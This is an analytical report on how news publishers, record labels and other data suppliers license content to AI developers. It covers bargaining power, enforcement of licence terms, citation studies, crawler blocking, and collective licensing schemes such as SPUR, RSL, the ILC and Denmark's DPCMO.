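Even a smaller loss of visits would weaken a publisher's threat to block an AI developer. If half of a newspaper's revenue depends on visits, losing 7% of them costs it about 3.5% of its revenue, roughly three times the share of revenue that News Corp earns from its two AI licences. The developer has little reason to believe that a single publisher will keep a block in place until it is paid.

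### What the developer can use instead

The cheapest substitute for withdrawn data is often another copy of it. Some blogs repost articles, and Wührl and colleagues describe "data laundering", in which a company uses a collection that a university or non-profit organisation gathered under more generous rules for research. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas point out that free public datasets also hold prices down, because buyers compare any paid archive with what they could get for nothing. A developer can usually buy from other suppliers too. Most licences aren't exclusive, so a news agency that already serves one developer can sell the same feed to another that has just lost a newspaper.

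Developers can also train on synthetic data, which is text written by a model. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas think it can replace some real data but not all, particularly not data on rare cases and new subjects. Synthetic data can also pass on material that a supplier has withdrawn, since a model trained on a medical publisher's textbooks can write its own explanations of the same diseases. Kandpal and colleagues left synthetic text out of their collection because the law on it is unsettled.

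Hired experts can supply what a model can't write reliably. In Taitler's game, a supplier shares its data to keep the developer from buying this substitute. Developers usually pay experts by the hour, plus a fee to the company that finds and manages them, so the price rises with the amount of text. The medical sites in the experiment by Fan and colleagues held about 10 billion tokens, or roughly 7.5 billion words. At an assumed ten cents a word, hiring experts to write that much would cost $750 million. A developer would need far less, because it could ask experts only for the material that its model gets wrong.

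None of these substitutes can report a council meeting that only one local newspaper attended. If the newspaper withdraws, the developer's model can't answer questions about that meeting. But if only a few hundred people would ask, the developer still has little reason to pay for the coverage.

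## How far can a supplier control what the model does?

An AI developer that agrees to pay a supplier may also accept conditions. Disney's agreement with OpenAI came with a long list of situations Disney didn't want its characters associated with. *AI answers cite 'narrow range' of top newsbrands* (Tobitt, 2026) reports that OpenAI also has to credit the *Guardian* when ChatGPT summarises or quotes its articles. A supplier can check some conditions by using the product like any other customer, but others concern files and models on the developer's computers, which the supplier usually can't see.

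| Condition | How the developer carries it out | What the supplier can check from outside |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Limits on what users may generate | Filters on requests and on finished output | Whether forbidden requests work |
| Credit and links | The retrieval system passes on each article's address, and the model attaches it to the answer | Whether sample answers name the right source |
| Opt-in by individual artists | A list decides whose recordings enter training and whose names users can pick | Whether a name is on offer, but not what the model trained on |
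| Limits on downloading | Monthly caps, encrypted streams and hidden marks in the audio | The caps, and leaks that a distributor notices |
| Audit | The developer opens its usage logs or training records | For retrieval, the supplier's own server logs |
| Deletion and expiry | The developer deletes files, loses the live feed or retires the model | Whether the old model is still on sale, but not whether copies remain |

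Training is the hardest use to check. When a chatbot fetches an article, the publisher's server records the visit, so the publisher can compare its count with the developer's. Training on a file the developer already has leaves no such record. To check for it, a supplier would need a contractual right to inspect the developer's files. Companies seldom mention such a right when they announce a deal, but the contracts are mostly confidential and may include one.

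Whether a supplier can be credited also depends on whether the model retrieves its work or was trained on it. A developer can link to a retrieved article because it comes with its address, but an answer drawn from the model's parameters has no source attached. Wührl and colleagues suggest that matching strings of words could trace some facts back to a source, but not a writer's style. A credit clause therefore makes sense in a retrieval licence but is close to unenforceable in a training licence. This particularly affects writers who want a reputation as well as money, since a blanket fee can pay them without readers learning their names.

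### Filters, fingerprints and watermarks

The simplest filter rejects requests that contain certain names. A user can often get around this by describing a singer's voice and era without naming her, so music services also examine the finished track.

The usual tool for blocking copies of a label's songs is an acoustic fingerprint. Software maps which pitches are loudest at each moment of a recording and stores the most prominent points as a short code. If a generated track produces nearly the same code as a song in the label's catalogue, the service can block it. The method still works after compression or with some background noise. But it can't recognise a new performance in a famous singer's voice, because no earlier recording matches. A label that cares about imitation needs a filter that recognises voices, and such a filter will sometimes block a voice that is similar only by chance.

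A watermark is an inaudible pattern that the generator adds to every track it makes. A detector can use the pattern to tell that a track came from that generator. The labels want watermarks mainly to trace tracks that users have taken out of the service, which requires someone outside the service to run the detector.

### Universal and Udio

In June 2024 the three major record companies, Universal, Sony and Warner, sued the song generators Suno and Udio. Universal settled with Udio in October 2025, and Warner settled with both start-ups the following month. Universal and Warner then asked for quite different products.

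Universal Music Group (2025) announced that Udio would open a new service in 2026 and train its models on authorised and licensed music. Until then, according to PPC Land, Udio would keep its existing product running inside what the companies called a "walled garden", with filters and fingerprinting. Users can make and play songs inside a walled garden but can't take them out. Udio switched off downloads immediately. After users protested, it gave them 48 hours to save the songs they had already made.

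Udio described its new service, Starstruck, to songwriters at an online event in April 2026. According to Music Business Worldwide's *Udio’s licensed AI music app will be called Starstruck*, users must pick an artist and a song, and only those who have opted in appear. Users can ask for one artist's version of another's song, new music under the old lyrics or a change of genre. They can also put their own words into an artist's voice, within limits on topic, language and style. The artist's label, publisher or other rights holder owns the resulting recording, and the fan pays a subscription to make and hear it.

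These rules deal with displacement more directly than a fee does. Every track starts from a licensed song, so each one can earn money for the people behind that song. Starstruck doesn't make anonymous background music, so nobody can use it to fill a playlist with that. An artist who has refused can also check the app for her name, although that won't tell her whether Udio trained on her recordings.

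Keeping the tracks inside the platform is harder. Udio plans to encrypt its streams, watermark every track and give fingerprints to distributors, the companies that deliver recordings to streaming services. In July it adopted an encryption service that works with Google's, Apple's and Microsoft's systems, according to Advanced Television's *Udio chooses BuyDRM to protect AI music platform* (2026). Encryption makes the stream hard to copy, but anyone can still record what comes out of a speaker. The fingerprints would then work only if distributors and streaming services checked for them, as the research firm Water & Music pointed out, and neither Universal nor Udio can make them check.

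Universal's later deals are also limited to artists who take part. Universal Music Group (2026) announced in September that ElevenLabs, an AI audio company, would build a platform where fans remix tracks by participating artists. Spotify's tool for covers and remixes of Universal's songs should arrive in early 2027 and may cost $4 to $5 a month, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Spotify plans Q1 2027 launch for AI covers and remixes tool* (2026). Starstruck seems to be late too. A September 2026 staff note from Warner's chief executive, Robert Kyncl, still listed Udio among the partners that had yet to launch, according to Axios' *Warner Music CEO says "creation-based" revenue for artists and songwriters* (2026). So most of Universal's strictest controls are promises that the public hasn't tested, except for the ban on downloads, which took effect as soon as the deal was signed.

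### Warner and Suno

Warner let Suno remain an open song generator, so users can still ask for a new song in any genre without choosing an artist. In return, Suno promised to replace its models with licensed ones during 2026, block downloads for free users and cap them for paying users, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Warner Music Group strikes ‘landmark’ deal with Suno*.

Suno's *An update to our downloads policy and Terms of Service* (2026) limited Pro subscribers to 20 downloads a month and Premier subscribers to 60, starting September 3. Neither group had a limit before, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Suno limits Pro subscribers to 20 song downloads per month*. A Pro subscriber pays $8 to $10 a month for 2,500 credits, which was enough to make 500 songs at Suno's earlier rate of five credits a song. The subscriber can now download about 4% of that number.

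Even with Suno's cap on downloads, its more than 2 million paying subscribers could together download at least 40 million songs a month. By comparison, the data company Luminate counted about 99,000 new recordings a day on streaming services in 2024, or roughly 3 million a month. Few subscribers will use their whole allowance, but the cap clearly won't keep Suno's music off streaming services. It should work better against people who export thousands of songs from one account to collect royalties, which Suno says is its purpose. But even they can get round it, because Suno sells extra downloads and sets no limit for Premier subscribers who work in Suno Studio, its editing tool.

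Suno originally announced that users couldn't download songs made on the free tier, but free users now get seven lifetime downloads for personal use. Outsiders can't tell whether Warner agreed to the change or what it got in exchange.

Suno released its new v6 models on September 9 and retired all the old ones that day. Its chief product officer, Jack Brody, said the company had trained v6 "entirely from scratch", as quoted in Music Business Worldwide's *Suno v6 AI music models launch in partnership with Warner Music, BMG* (2026). The training data combined licensed music with information about users' preferences and included nothing from Universal or Sony. Suno makes two versions of each song and records which one the user likes better.

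Starting again with a new model is the most thorough form of deletion available, and few suppliers have obtained it. Even so, Suno didn't discard everything. According to Axios' *Suno launches new AI music models with Warner, BMG* (2026), v6 incorporates lessons about technique and preferences from the earlier models. Some of those preferences presumably came from people comparing songs made by the old models, and Suno has admitted in court that it trained on audio taken from YouTube. Users also keep the songs they made with the old models in their libraries and can turn them into new covers and remixes with v6.

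Warner could open Suno to check that the old models had gone, but it couldn't check the training data that way. Suno made its admission about YouTube in its answer to the lawsuit that Universal and Sony are still pursuing. The lawsuit requires Suno to respond to the labels' allegations and hand over evidence, so a label that sues can learn things about a developer's training that a label relying on an announcement cannot.

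Kyncl called licensing the "most effective lever" Warner has for protecting its artists and songwriters, but said lawsuits and legislation still matter. Licensing and litigation are hard to separate in Suno's case, because Warner had a $500 million claim against Suno when they negotiated. Suno was paying to end a lawsuit as well as to get music. Suno also had its own reasons to retire models that other companies were suing over. The download cap is better evidence of the labels' influence, because it made Suno's paid product less attractive. Suno had passed $300 million in annual recurring revenue by February 2026 and would have had little reason to restrict subscribers without pressure from the music industry.

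Believe, the French company that owns the distributor TuneCore, had another way to apply pressure. In April 2026 it refused to deliver music made with Suno to streaming services, and in September it signed a licence with Suno. The refusal threatened a way for Suno's users to publish their songs, though neither company has said that it led to the deal.

Warner's artists cannot yet opt in to individual AI songs. TheWrap's *Warner Music Group Settles $500 Million Suno Lawsuit, Sets AI Partnership* reports that when the deal was announced, Kyncl said artists and songwriters should be able to opt in before anyone used their names, voices or compositions in new AI songs. Brody calls products built around artists who opt in "phase two". For now, Suno still blocks users from directly asking for a song in the likeness of a known artist, and Warner's artists have been promised a share of revenue, but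 they have no say over individual songs. The singer Jason Isbell and three other musicians sued Suno in September, accusing it of using their names and likenesses without consent, which Suno denies.

Universal's conditions apply only to the services it signs with. Suno launched v6 without Universal's catalogue, and Universal's agreement with Udio doesn't stop Suno's songs from competing with Universal's artists. Warner's conditions have had a wider effect because the download cap applies to every song on Suno, including those that don't draw on Warner's music.

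### Does a licence buy a place in the answers?

Unlike the labels, news publishers ask for prominence in a chatbot's answers. *The Atlantic* expected its OpenAI deal to influence how ChatGPT presents news. If a chatbot favoured the publishers its developer pays, every other publisher would have a reason to sign a deal.

The Institute for Public Policy Research (IPPR), a British think tank, collected the most-cited evidence in October and November 2025. It put 100 AI-written news questions, on topics from politics to sport, to ChatGPT, Gemini, Perplexity and Google's AI Overviews, and counted the sources of the more than 2,500 links in their answers. Google produced an overview for only 61 of the questions. According to IPPR's *Revealed* (2026), ChatGPT used the *Guardian*, which has a licence with OpenAI, in 58% of its answers. It never used the BBC, which blocks AI crawlers and is the most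 popular news source in Britain.

The other three tools make this look much less like a reward for signing.

| Tool | Most-cited news source | Answers that used it | Share of the tool's news links | Source's position at the time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ChatGPT | *Guardian* | 58% | 27% | Licensed to OpenAI |
| Gemini | *Guardian* | 53% | 37% | No announced licence for Gemini |
| AI Overviews | BBC | 52.5% | 41% | Could not refuse without losing visibility in Google Search |
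| Perplexity | BBC | 36% | 31% | Blocked Perplexity's crawler |

Gemini used the *Guardian* almost as often as ChatGPT did, although Google had not announced a licence with the newspaper. Google began a commercial pilot with the *Guardian* and several other publishers that December, after the test. With 100 questions per tool, the margin of error on the difference is about 14 percentage points either way, so chance alone could easily produce a gap of five points. The *Guardian* did better on Gemini than on ChatGPT when measured by links.

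Other licensors fared badly on ChatGPT. The *Sun*, which is covered by News Corp's agreement with OpenAI, appeared in 1% of the answers. The *Independent*, which had announced no such agreement, came third. It is free to read, like the *Guardian*, and covers most of the subjects in the test. A search system looking for a readable page about a British news story would probably find both papers without any instruction to favour either.

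A licence may still have mattered a great deal to the *Guardian* by getting its articles into ChatGPT's answers at all. The newspaper blocked OpenAI's crawler in 2023, before it signed a deal. Without the deal, it might have kept the block and disappeared from ChatGPT, as the BBC did. The *Financial Times*, ChatGPT's fourth most common source, probably benefited in the same way, because its paywall would keep most of its articles out of an unlicensed chatbot. On this reading, a licence gives the chatbot access to a publisher's articles, and the search system then ranks them much as it would rank those of any other site.

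IPPR's data can't show whether payment also improves a publisher's ranking. Testing that would mean asking the same questions before and after a licence began, using AI tools from both the developer that signed and one that didn't. IPPR asked its questions once, and it notes that the sources AI tools cite can change overnight. It also campaigns for AI companies to pay publishers through collective licences, though its figures for Gemini give little support to the idea that payment improves ranking.

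AI tools concentrate their news links on a few brands. Nielsen's *Generative AI news discovery looks much more concentrated* calculates a standard measure of market concentration for each of four tools by summing the squared percentage shares of its top ten news brands. All four scored far higher than any way of reaching online news in Britain in 2017, including search, social media and direct visits. Nielsen warns that the comparison is loose, because the 2017 figures come mostly from tracking real people and IPPR's figures for the AI tools come from test questions. Payment is unlikely to be the main reason for the concentration, since the two tools that linked most heavily to one brand, AI Overviews and Gemini, had no announced licence with it.

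### What blocking changes

The clearest evidence that publishers can keep their work out of AI answers, when the developer offers an opt-out and honours it, comes from two Google products. AI Overviews and Gemini both have access to Google's knowledge of the web, but AI Overviews used the BBC in more than half of its answers and Gemini never did. The BBC's quality and popularity were the same in both cases. The difference was that a publisher could keep its articles out of Gemini without harming its position in Google Search, but couldn't yet do the same for AI Overviews.

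Blocking a crawler may not keep a publisher's content out of an AI system's answers. The BBC blocked Perplexity's crawler and threatened to sue the company, but was still Perplexity's most-cited news source. Cloudflare, which runs infrastructure for many websites, accused Perplexity of using undeclared crawlers to get round such blocks. Perplexity says that it respects them and has changed its agreements with outside crawling companies so that they do too.

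Suzgun and colleagues found the same split in their 2026 test, with BBC citation rates ranging from zero for Claude 4.5 Sonnet to 28.5% for Grok 4. They think this reflects how strictly each company obeys the BBC's refusal at least as much as how well its search works. They point to a test by the security firm DataDome, in which one request for Grok to open a page set off 16 visits from 12 internet addresses, none of which identified itself as Grok. A publisher that blocks crawlers by name can't stop unidentified visits like these.

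Search quality also affects how often a model cites a publisher. Grok 4 was asked 25 questions a day in each of six regional tests. It cited the BBC about eight or nine times a day in five of them, but only about twice a day in the Hindi one. Grok's developer presumably crawled the BBC the same way for all six tests, so the most likely explanation is that its search tool found fewer of the Hindi articles.

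Blocking controls credit better than it controls information, since the chatbots that left the BBC out still found most of its facts elsewhere.

### Does the credit come out right?

A publisher that has negotiated for credit also needs the chatbot to name the right article. In March 2025 Klaudia Jaźwińska and Aisvarya Chandrasekar tested this for the Tow Center, a journalism research centre at Columbia University. They took ten articles from each of 20 publishers, copied a passage from each article and asked eight AI search tools for the headline, publisher, date and web address. They used only passages for which an ordinary Google search returned the original article in the first three results. The tools gave wrong answers to more than 60% of the 1,600 queries. Perplexity got 37% wrong and Grok 3 got 94%.

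Licensing articles to an AI company didn't guarantee that its tools would identify them correctly. Hearst, which owns the *San Francisco Chronicle*, had a deal with OpenAI, and the *Chronicle* allowed OpenAI's search crawler in, but ChatGPT identified only one of the paper's ten passages. *Time* had deals with both OpenAI and Perplexity and was among the publishers that the tools identified most accurately, though neither company's tools got all ten passages right. Ten passages are too few to rank publishers, and a famous magazine might do well without a licence. Blocking crawlers didn't reliably prevent identification. Perplexity's paid version recognised nearly a third of 90 passages from sites that it shouldn't have been able to read.

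These results are old for a product that changes so quickly, and search tools have improved since. The chatbots that Suzgun and colleagues tested in 2026 found the facts far more often. But a link still doesn't show that an answer is right. GPT-5 gave at least one link in 98% of its answers but ranked fifth of six for accuracy, while Gemini 3 Pro gave links least often, in 85% of its answers, and ranked third. All six had instructions to cite their sources, so ordinary users may see fewer links.

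Publishers can run such tests themselves, since anyone can ask a chatbot about an article. But they can't count how often they are credited across millions of private conversations, so for totals they have to rely on the developer's reports or on visits to their own sites. Even with automated access, researchers had trouble tracing Gemini's citations, because many were Google redirect addresses that software couldn't follow to the underlying page.

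### Values and safety

Suppliers have demonstrably changed how products depict their artists and characters, whether answers can name them, and who can take copies away. But a model's wider conduct also includes what it refuses to do, whether it flatters or misleads users, and how it treats disputed political questions. Developers shape that conduct mainly through written rules and a later stage of training in which people or other models rate its answers. A licence for an archive does not give the supplier a part in that stage.

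The announced terms include a few promises that come close to giving a supplier control over the model. OpenAI promised Disney controls against harmful content in Sora, but it had good reason to have them anyway. News Corp agreed to share journalistic expertise with OpenAI, but neither company appears to have pointed to any resulting change in ChatGPT. Most contracts are private, so a supplier may have obtained more, but there is no public evidence of it.

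An archive could in principle affect a model's outlook just by being in the training data, but the effect of any one archive is probably tiny. A newspaper with two million articles of 1,000 tokens each would supply about one in every 7,500 of Llama 3's training tokens. The experiments that removed suppliers' text from training mostly measured knowledge and language skills, so they provide little evidence about whether that text affects a model's outlook.

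Suppliers are more likely to influence answers through retrieval, because a chatbot that relies heavily on one newspaper may pass on its choice of stories and its framing. IPPR worries that a narrow range of sources could amplify particular viewpoints without users noticing. ChatGPT used the left-leaning *Guardian* in 58% of answers and the right-leaning *Telegraph* in 4%. But IPPR counted links and did not score the answers for political slant. Gemini also relied mostly on the *Guardian*, without an announced licence, so the *Guardian*'s licensing deal may not be the cause of any slant in ChatGPT's answers.

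A publisher's name can also appear under answers it would never have printed. Suzgun and colleagues rewrote some of their questions to include a subtle false premise, as a user who misremembered a story might. Chatbots that had answered 88% to 96% of the original questions correctly got only 19% to 70% of the rewritten ones right, and the most easily misled chatbot accepted the false premise 64% of the time. Paying for better articles wouldn't fix this, because the model has to detect that the article contradicts the question.

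A publisher could still make accuracy a condition of a retrieval licence. It could test the chatbot every month with questions about its own stories, some based on true claims and some on false ones, and cut off its live feed if the scores fall.

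## Can suppliers bargain together?

If one newspaper cuts off its live feed, the chatbot may just use a competitor's report of the same event. *When Search Eats the Web* (2026) models a search engine that answers questions from publishers' pages. It finds that a lone publisher's threat to opt out is weak, but that a collective opt-out would make the engine worse. Yet nearly all the large deals so far are between one supplier and one AI developer.

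### Why suppliers sign one at a time

*Naked Exclusion* (Rasmusen, Ramseyer and Wiley, 1991) describes a monopolist that wants to keep a rival out of its market. In one example, the monopolist has 100 customers, and the rival must serve at least 15 of them to cover its costs. If 86 customers sign agreements not to buy from the rival, it stays out and all 100 keep paying the monopoly price. A customer who expects the others to sign loses nothing by signing too, so the monopolist may need to pay very little for the agreements. Every customer would have been better off if they had all refused.

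That version depends on the customers' pessimism. Segal and Whinston pointed out in 2000 that the monopolist doesn't need pessimistic customers if it can make them different offers, because it can pay some of them well and the rest nothing. Rasmusen, Ramseyer and Wiley (2000) thanked them in their reply, *Naked Exclusion*, for improving the analysis and stressed that such contracts are profitable only under limited conditions.

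An AI developer that needs articles can use the same method. Suppose ten publishers each earn 10, but if any three supply articles to an AI product, each of the ten earns only 4. The developer offers 6.1 to each of three named publishers and nothing to the others. The table shows what one of the three ends up with.

| How many of the other nine sign | If it refuses | If it signs |
| --- | --- | --- |
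| None or one | 10 | 16.1 |
| Two | 10 | 10.1 |
| Three or more | 4 | 10.1 |

Signing is better in every row, so each of the three publishers signs regardless of what it expects the others to do. The developer pays them 18.3 in total, which leaves each 0.1 ahead. The other seven receive nothing and lose 6 each, or 42 in total. The developer has to compensate only the publishers whose signatures it needs, so a product worth 20 to it goes ahead even though it costs the publishers 60.

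The price can fall much further if the developer approaches the publishers in turn and each can see who has signed. The first publisher knows that if it refuses, the developer can try the other nine and would, if necessary, pay the last three 6.1 each. The product will therefore appear whether or not the first publisher signs, and that publisher will have 4 if it refuses or 4.1 if it signs for a fee of 0.1. The next two publishers face the same choice, so the developer pays 0.3 in all. Rasmusen and colleagues give a similar example in which a monopolist that has paid 70 customers can sign the remaining 30 for nothing, because each knows the monopolist could still afford to pay the last few.

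If the ten publishers negotiated as one, they would ask for at least 60. A smaller group would need eight members to have this power, because if only seven joined, the other three could supply the product. *Creative Ownership in the Age of AI* (2026) reaches a related result in a model of copyright, where creators who combine their works and sue together have a stronger claim. A group licence may therefore be worth more than the individual licences combined.

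Landeo and Spier tested the theory experimentally in *Naked Exclusion*. When the seller had to offer every buyer the same terms, letting the buyers talk beforehand made exclusion less common and the seller's offers more generous. When the seller could favour some buyers, exclusion became more common, and sellers tried to divide the buyers more often if the buyers could talk. Meetings between publishers may therefore achieve little as long as developers can choose whom to pay. Secret offers made it harder for the seller to exclude rivals profitably, but AI deals are only partly secret. Developers usually announce their partners and keep the prices private, so the next publisher can see that others have signed.

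### Where real markets differ

The example probably exaggerates what publishers could save by refusing, because OpenAI had trained ChatGPT on news articles before any publisher signed. If all ten publishers would fall to 4 whatever they did, each should accept any fee, and a joint refusal would save nothing. Fees would then be low more because publishers' threats to refuse were weak than because the industry was divided. A joint refusal could matter more for live articles, which publishers can still withhold.

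Real losses also build up gradually, rather than all at once when a third publisher signs. Each extra newspaper improves a chatbot's answers a little and draws a few more readers away from the others, so a developer may want a fourth and a fifth. Several developers are buying, most licences aren't exclusive, and contracts come up for renewal. A publisher that sold cheaply in 2024 can ask for more in 2027 if its articles have proved useful.

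Madhav Chinnappa, a consultant who spent over a decade at Google, told the Reuters Institute that OpenAI appears to sign one publisher per country, usually the largest, while Google signs a handful more. Publishers without a deal get no fee, and their readers can use the same chatbot.

### Shared standards without a shared price

The BBC, the *Financial Times*, the *Guardian*, the *Telegraph* and Sky News founded Standards for Publisher Usage Rights (SPUR) in February 2026. The coalition doubled in October to more than 80 members in over 20 countries, according to *NYT, AFP and Economist join SPUR coalition on AI use of news* (Stanciuc, 2026). The new members included Agence France-Presse and publishers' associations from several countries.

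SPUR's members make their own licensing deals, so SPUR sets no price, handles no money and can't refuse a developer on anyone's behalf. Its first standard, also from October, gives AI companies a common way to record each time they retrieve an article, use it in an answer, cite it or show it to a user, and to send those records to the publisher. The records would help publishers when they renew their deals, since they now negotiate without knowing how often a chatbot uses their work. But developers don't have to keep the records, and the standard doesn't cover training.

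Under the Really Simple Licensing (RSL) standard, a site adds a file setting the terms on which crawlers may use its pages. The terms can be free use, a ban, or a price, set by the publisher, for each page fetched or each answer that uses it. RSL (2025) announced version 1.0 with the support of more than 1,500 organisations, including the internet infrastructure companies Cloudflare and Akamai, which can check crawlers before they reach a page.

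An ordinary robots.txt file can only allow or forbid crawling, while an RSL file can also set terms for access, such as payment. *When Search Eats the Web* argues that draft standards of this kind still lack legal force. A crawler can ignore a demand for payment just as it can ignore a ban, unless a company like Cloudflare blocks it.

### One licence for thousands of sites

The organisation behind the standard also runs a collective, which sells one licence covering the work of all its members. The collective began in September 2025, and co-founder Doug Leeds told Digiday that it planned to sign up publishers before approaching AI companies. In November 2026 it took the name Internet Licensing Collective (ILC) and announced its first customer, Yahoo's answer engine Scout. According to a launch statement quoted in *The Internet Licensing Collective Pays Publisher For AI Usage* (Schwartz, 2026),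 it includes more than 3,000 media brands, owners and platforms.

Yahoo pays a blanket fee tied to its revenue. Leeds wouldn't disclose the amount in the Digiday interview that Deck excerpted, but he said the percentage rises as a licensee's revenue grows, so a start-up can afford to join. The ILC then divides the money among its members based on how much of their content Scout uses and whether it credits them. The collective is a non-profit that charges no dues and, like the American songwriters' society ASCAP, keeps part of the income to cover its costs.

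Members of the RSL collective give up very little. *RSL's AI-use compensation plan for news* (Veseling, 2026) reports that a publisher can join one month and leave the next, and can negotiate directly with any AI company if it expects a better deal. It can also exclude particular content or opt out of particular licences, according to the Reuters Institute. These terms make joining easy, but they mean the collective can't promise to withhold its members' work. If the collective refused a developer's offer, the developer could offer the equivalent of 6.1 to the three members it most wanted.

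The members and supporters that the ILC names include AP, the *Guardian*, People Inc., Reddit and USA Today, each of which already has its own licence with at least one large AI developer. The ILC can therefore offer OpenAI or Google mostly sites that those companies haven't thought worth a contract. Those sites may still be worth something together, since they cover towns and subjects that the large ones ignore, and one agreement is cheaper than the 100,000 separate ones that John Boyden, the ILC's head of partnerships, says AI companies would otherwise need.

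Yahoo's licence isn't strong evidence of demand either. Boyden's organisation listed Yahoo among the publishers it represented in April 2026, seven months before Yahoo became the first licensee. Yahoo earns money from its own news pages, so it has more reason than OpenAI to want such a system to work. An agreement with a developer that has no publishing business would be better evidence.

The collective's supporters expect far more. On the day of the launch, Mather Economics, a publishing analytics firm, estimated that collective licensing could bring publishers 15% to 35% of AI companies' revenue. Boyden has called it a $100 billion opportunity. Streaming services pay music owners an even larger share, about two thirds of revenue at Spotify, but the major labels can withdraw songs that Spotify can't replace. To get a similar share, the ILC would need to be able to withhold content that AI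 companies can't replace.

### A whole country negotiates as one

Denmark has come closest to the united industry in the example. In 2021 its news publishers set up a joint body, DPCMO, which the Reuters Institute describes as representing almost all Danish news, including the public broadcaster. DPCMO has interim agreements with Google, Bing and three smaller search engines for the snippets they show in results, though it is still arguing with Google about the final price. It also licensed ProRata, the start-up that works with hundreds of publishers, to build a chatbot that uses only licensed Danish content.

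No Danish publisher has made a separate deal with OpenAI, so OpenAI couldn't sign with just one, as it has in other countries. It hasn't paid DPCMO, the publishers' group, either. DPCMO's chief executive, Karen Rønde, says that OpenAI and Google don't dispute having trained on Danish articles but refuse to pay for them. DPCMO proposed mediation or arbitration to several technology companies, many of which declined, and in February 2026 it announced lawsuits against OpenAI and LinkedIn.

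Danish publishers have therefore given up whatever the largest of them could have earned alone, in return for a claim that may not succeed. Their unity stopped OpenAI from dividing them, but OpenAI already had their old articles. It would also lose few users without Danish news, because Denmark has only about six million people. Unity among English-language publishers would matter much more, but it would require many more publishers in several countries to cooperate.

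### Charging crawlers by the page

Cloudflare, TollBit and Microsoft offer publishers a way to get paid without a private contract or a collective. Since mid-2025 Cloudflare has blocked AI crawlers by default on new customers' sites. Sites can charge crawlers for each page they request, and Cloudflare passes on the money. TollBit works in much the same way, and each publisher sets its own rates. Microsoft's marketplace, which opened in early 2026, lets publishers state their terms and pays them according to use. The first buyer was Microsoft itself, for its Copilot assistant.

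| Scheme | Who sets the price | Who gets the money | Known licensees | Who can refuse |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SPUR | Each member, in its own deals | No money passes through it | None | Each member |
| RSL standard | Each site, in a file | The site | None announced | The site, if crawlers obey |
| ILC | The collective and the licensee | Members, by use and credit | Yahoo | Each member |
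| DPCMO | The collective and the licensee | Its Danish members | Google, Bing, ProRata and others | The collective |
| Cloudflare | Each site, per request | The site that supplied the page | Not disclosed | The site |
| TollBit | Each site, per page | The site that supplied the page | Not disclosed | The site |
| Microsoft | Publishers, within Microsoft's system | Publishers, by use | Microsoft | The publisher |

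Bulk deals charge the same rate for a routine news item and a valuable technical guide. *Pay-Per-Crawl Pricing for AI* (2026) points out that pricing each page avoids this problem. It also explains that an auction wouldn't find the right price, because any number of crawlers can read the same article, whereas advertisers bid for a search slot that only one of them can have.

Paid crawling still leaves publishers competing with one another. Sending a page to a bot costs a site almost nothing, so if ten sites carry the same agency report and one charges a tenth of a cent, the others can't charge a whole cent. Prices should fall less for a story that only one site has. Local newspapers have such stories, but few people ask about them, which is also the problem for the small site that might earn $120 a year.

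Cloudflare's default may help publishers act together more than its prices do, because it caused many sites to block AI crawlers at the same time without any agreement between them. But those sites now depend on Cloudflare, which decides how the system works and which crawlers it recognises as legitimate. Courtney Radsch of Brookings compares this to online advertising, where independent companies once stood between publishers and advertisers and Google ended up controlling much of the market.

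Ownership is a problem for the newer marketplaces too. Microsoft runs one and buys from it, while the *New York Times* is suing the company over unlicensed copying. A buyer that owns a marketplace can see what every publisher charges and what rival AI companies use. Most of the start-ups rely on venture capital, and Radsch warns that a large technology company could buy them. The ILC is less exposed to this because it is a non-profit that publishers helped to design.

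### Competition law and the music model

Rival publishers can't simply agree on a price for their articles. US courts normally treat price-fixing between competitors as illegal without considering whether it had benefits, and a joint refusal to sell carries a similar risk. SPUR avoids the problem by leaving each member to set its own prices. A bill to exempt news publishers from these rules has stalled in Congress. *Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration* (2025) cites another route, Parker immunity, which protects arrangements that a US state authorises and supervises.

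American songwriters have licensed their work together since 1914, when they founded ASCAP. A radio station pays ASCAP one fee and may play any song by its members. The Supreme Court held in 1979 that such blanket licences aren't automatically illegal, partly because nobody could negotiate for every song separately and partly because songwriters could still sell licences themselves. The ILC also lets its members sell their own licences, which prevents it from withholding their work but helps keep it within the law.

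ASCAP can't withhold songs. Its settlement with the US government requires it to license anyone who applies, and a federal judge sets the fee if the two sides disagree. It gets paid because a station that plays its songs without a licence will almost certainly lose in court. AI developers have won some of their cases over training, so a collective of data suppliers can't count on a judge to make them pay. Music also has fewer substitutes than news.

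Collecting societies have started to offer AI licences. STIM, which represents Swedish songwriters, introduced one in September 2025, with the start-up Songfox as its first customer. The Copyright Clearance Center in the United States and the Copyright Licensing Agency in Britain have announced licences for text. In *Collective Management*, a paper on the Copyright Clearance Center's own website, Gervais and Finlay (2026) stress that without collective licensing a single company would have to deal with many owners in many countries.

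Wolters Kluwer's *Collective Licensing for Gen AI Training* is more doubtful. It cites a 2025 Council of the EU questionnaire that found collective licences for AI training remain rare. These licences cover only owners who know about them and join, so a developer that buys one still faces claims from everyone else. The large suppliers a developer most wants can negotiate directly, which weakens the collecting society that represents the rest.

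### Laws that force a negotiation

Australia took a different approach in 2021 with its News Media Bargaining Code. The government can designate a technology platform, which must then negotiate with news publishers, including groups of them. If they can't agree, each side submits a final offer and an arbitrator must choose one of the two. Neither side gains by making an extreme offer, because the arbitrator would probably pick the other side's.

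In the example, if an arbitrator would give every publisher about what it lost, the seven publishers without an offer could each claim 6. The developer would owe a total of about 60, so it would launch the product only if the product was worth more than that.

Australia has never designated a platform under its bargaining law. To avoid designation, Google and Facebook signed deals with publishers reportedly worth more than A$200 million a year, though Facebook first blocked news in the country for about a week. In 2024 Facebook's owner, Meta, said it wouldn't renew its deals. Canada passed a similar law in 2023, and Meta removed news from Facebook and Instagram there. Google agreed to pay C$100 million a year to a single collective, which shares the money among news organisations mainly according to how many journalists they employ.

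A platform can escape a bargaining law by dropping news. An AI developer might find this even easier, because a chatbot that stopped linking to Canadian newspapers could still answer many questions from what it learned in training and from other sites. A law based on links, like Canada's, would not cover those answers. A bargaining law for AI would have to apply to training or to the content of answers, and an arbitrator would need records of how the developer used each publisher's work.

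### Licences that owners can't refuse

A statutory licence goes further than a bargaining law by letting every developer use the works at a price set by a regulator. The European Parliament's *The economics of copyright and AI* (2025) recommends one. Radsch prefers a version that lets publishers opt out and make their own deals. In a March 2026 resolution, the Parliament itself called for voluntary collective licences by sector instead.

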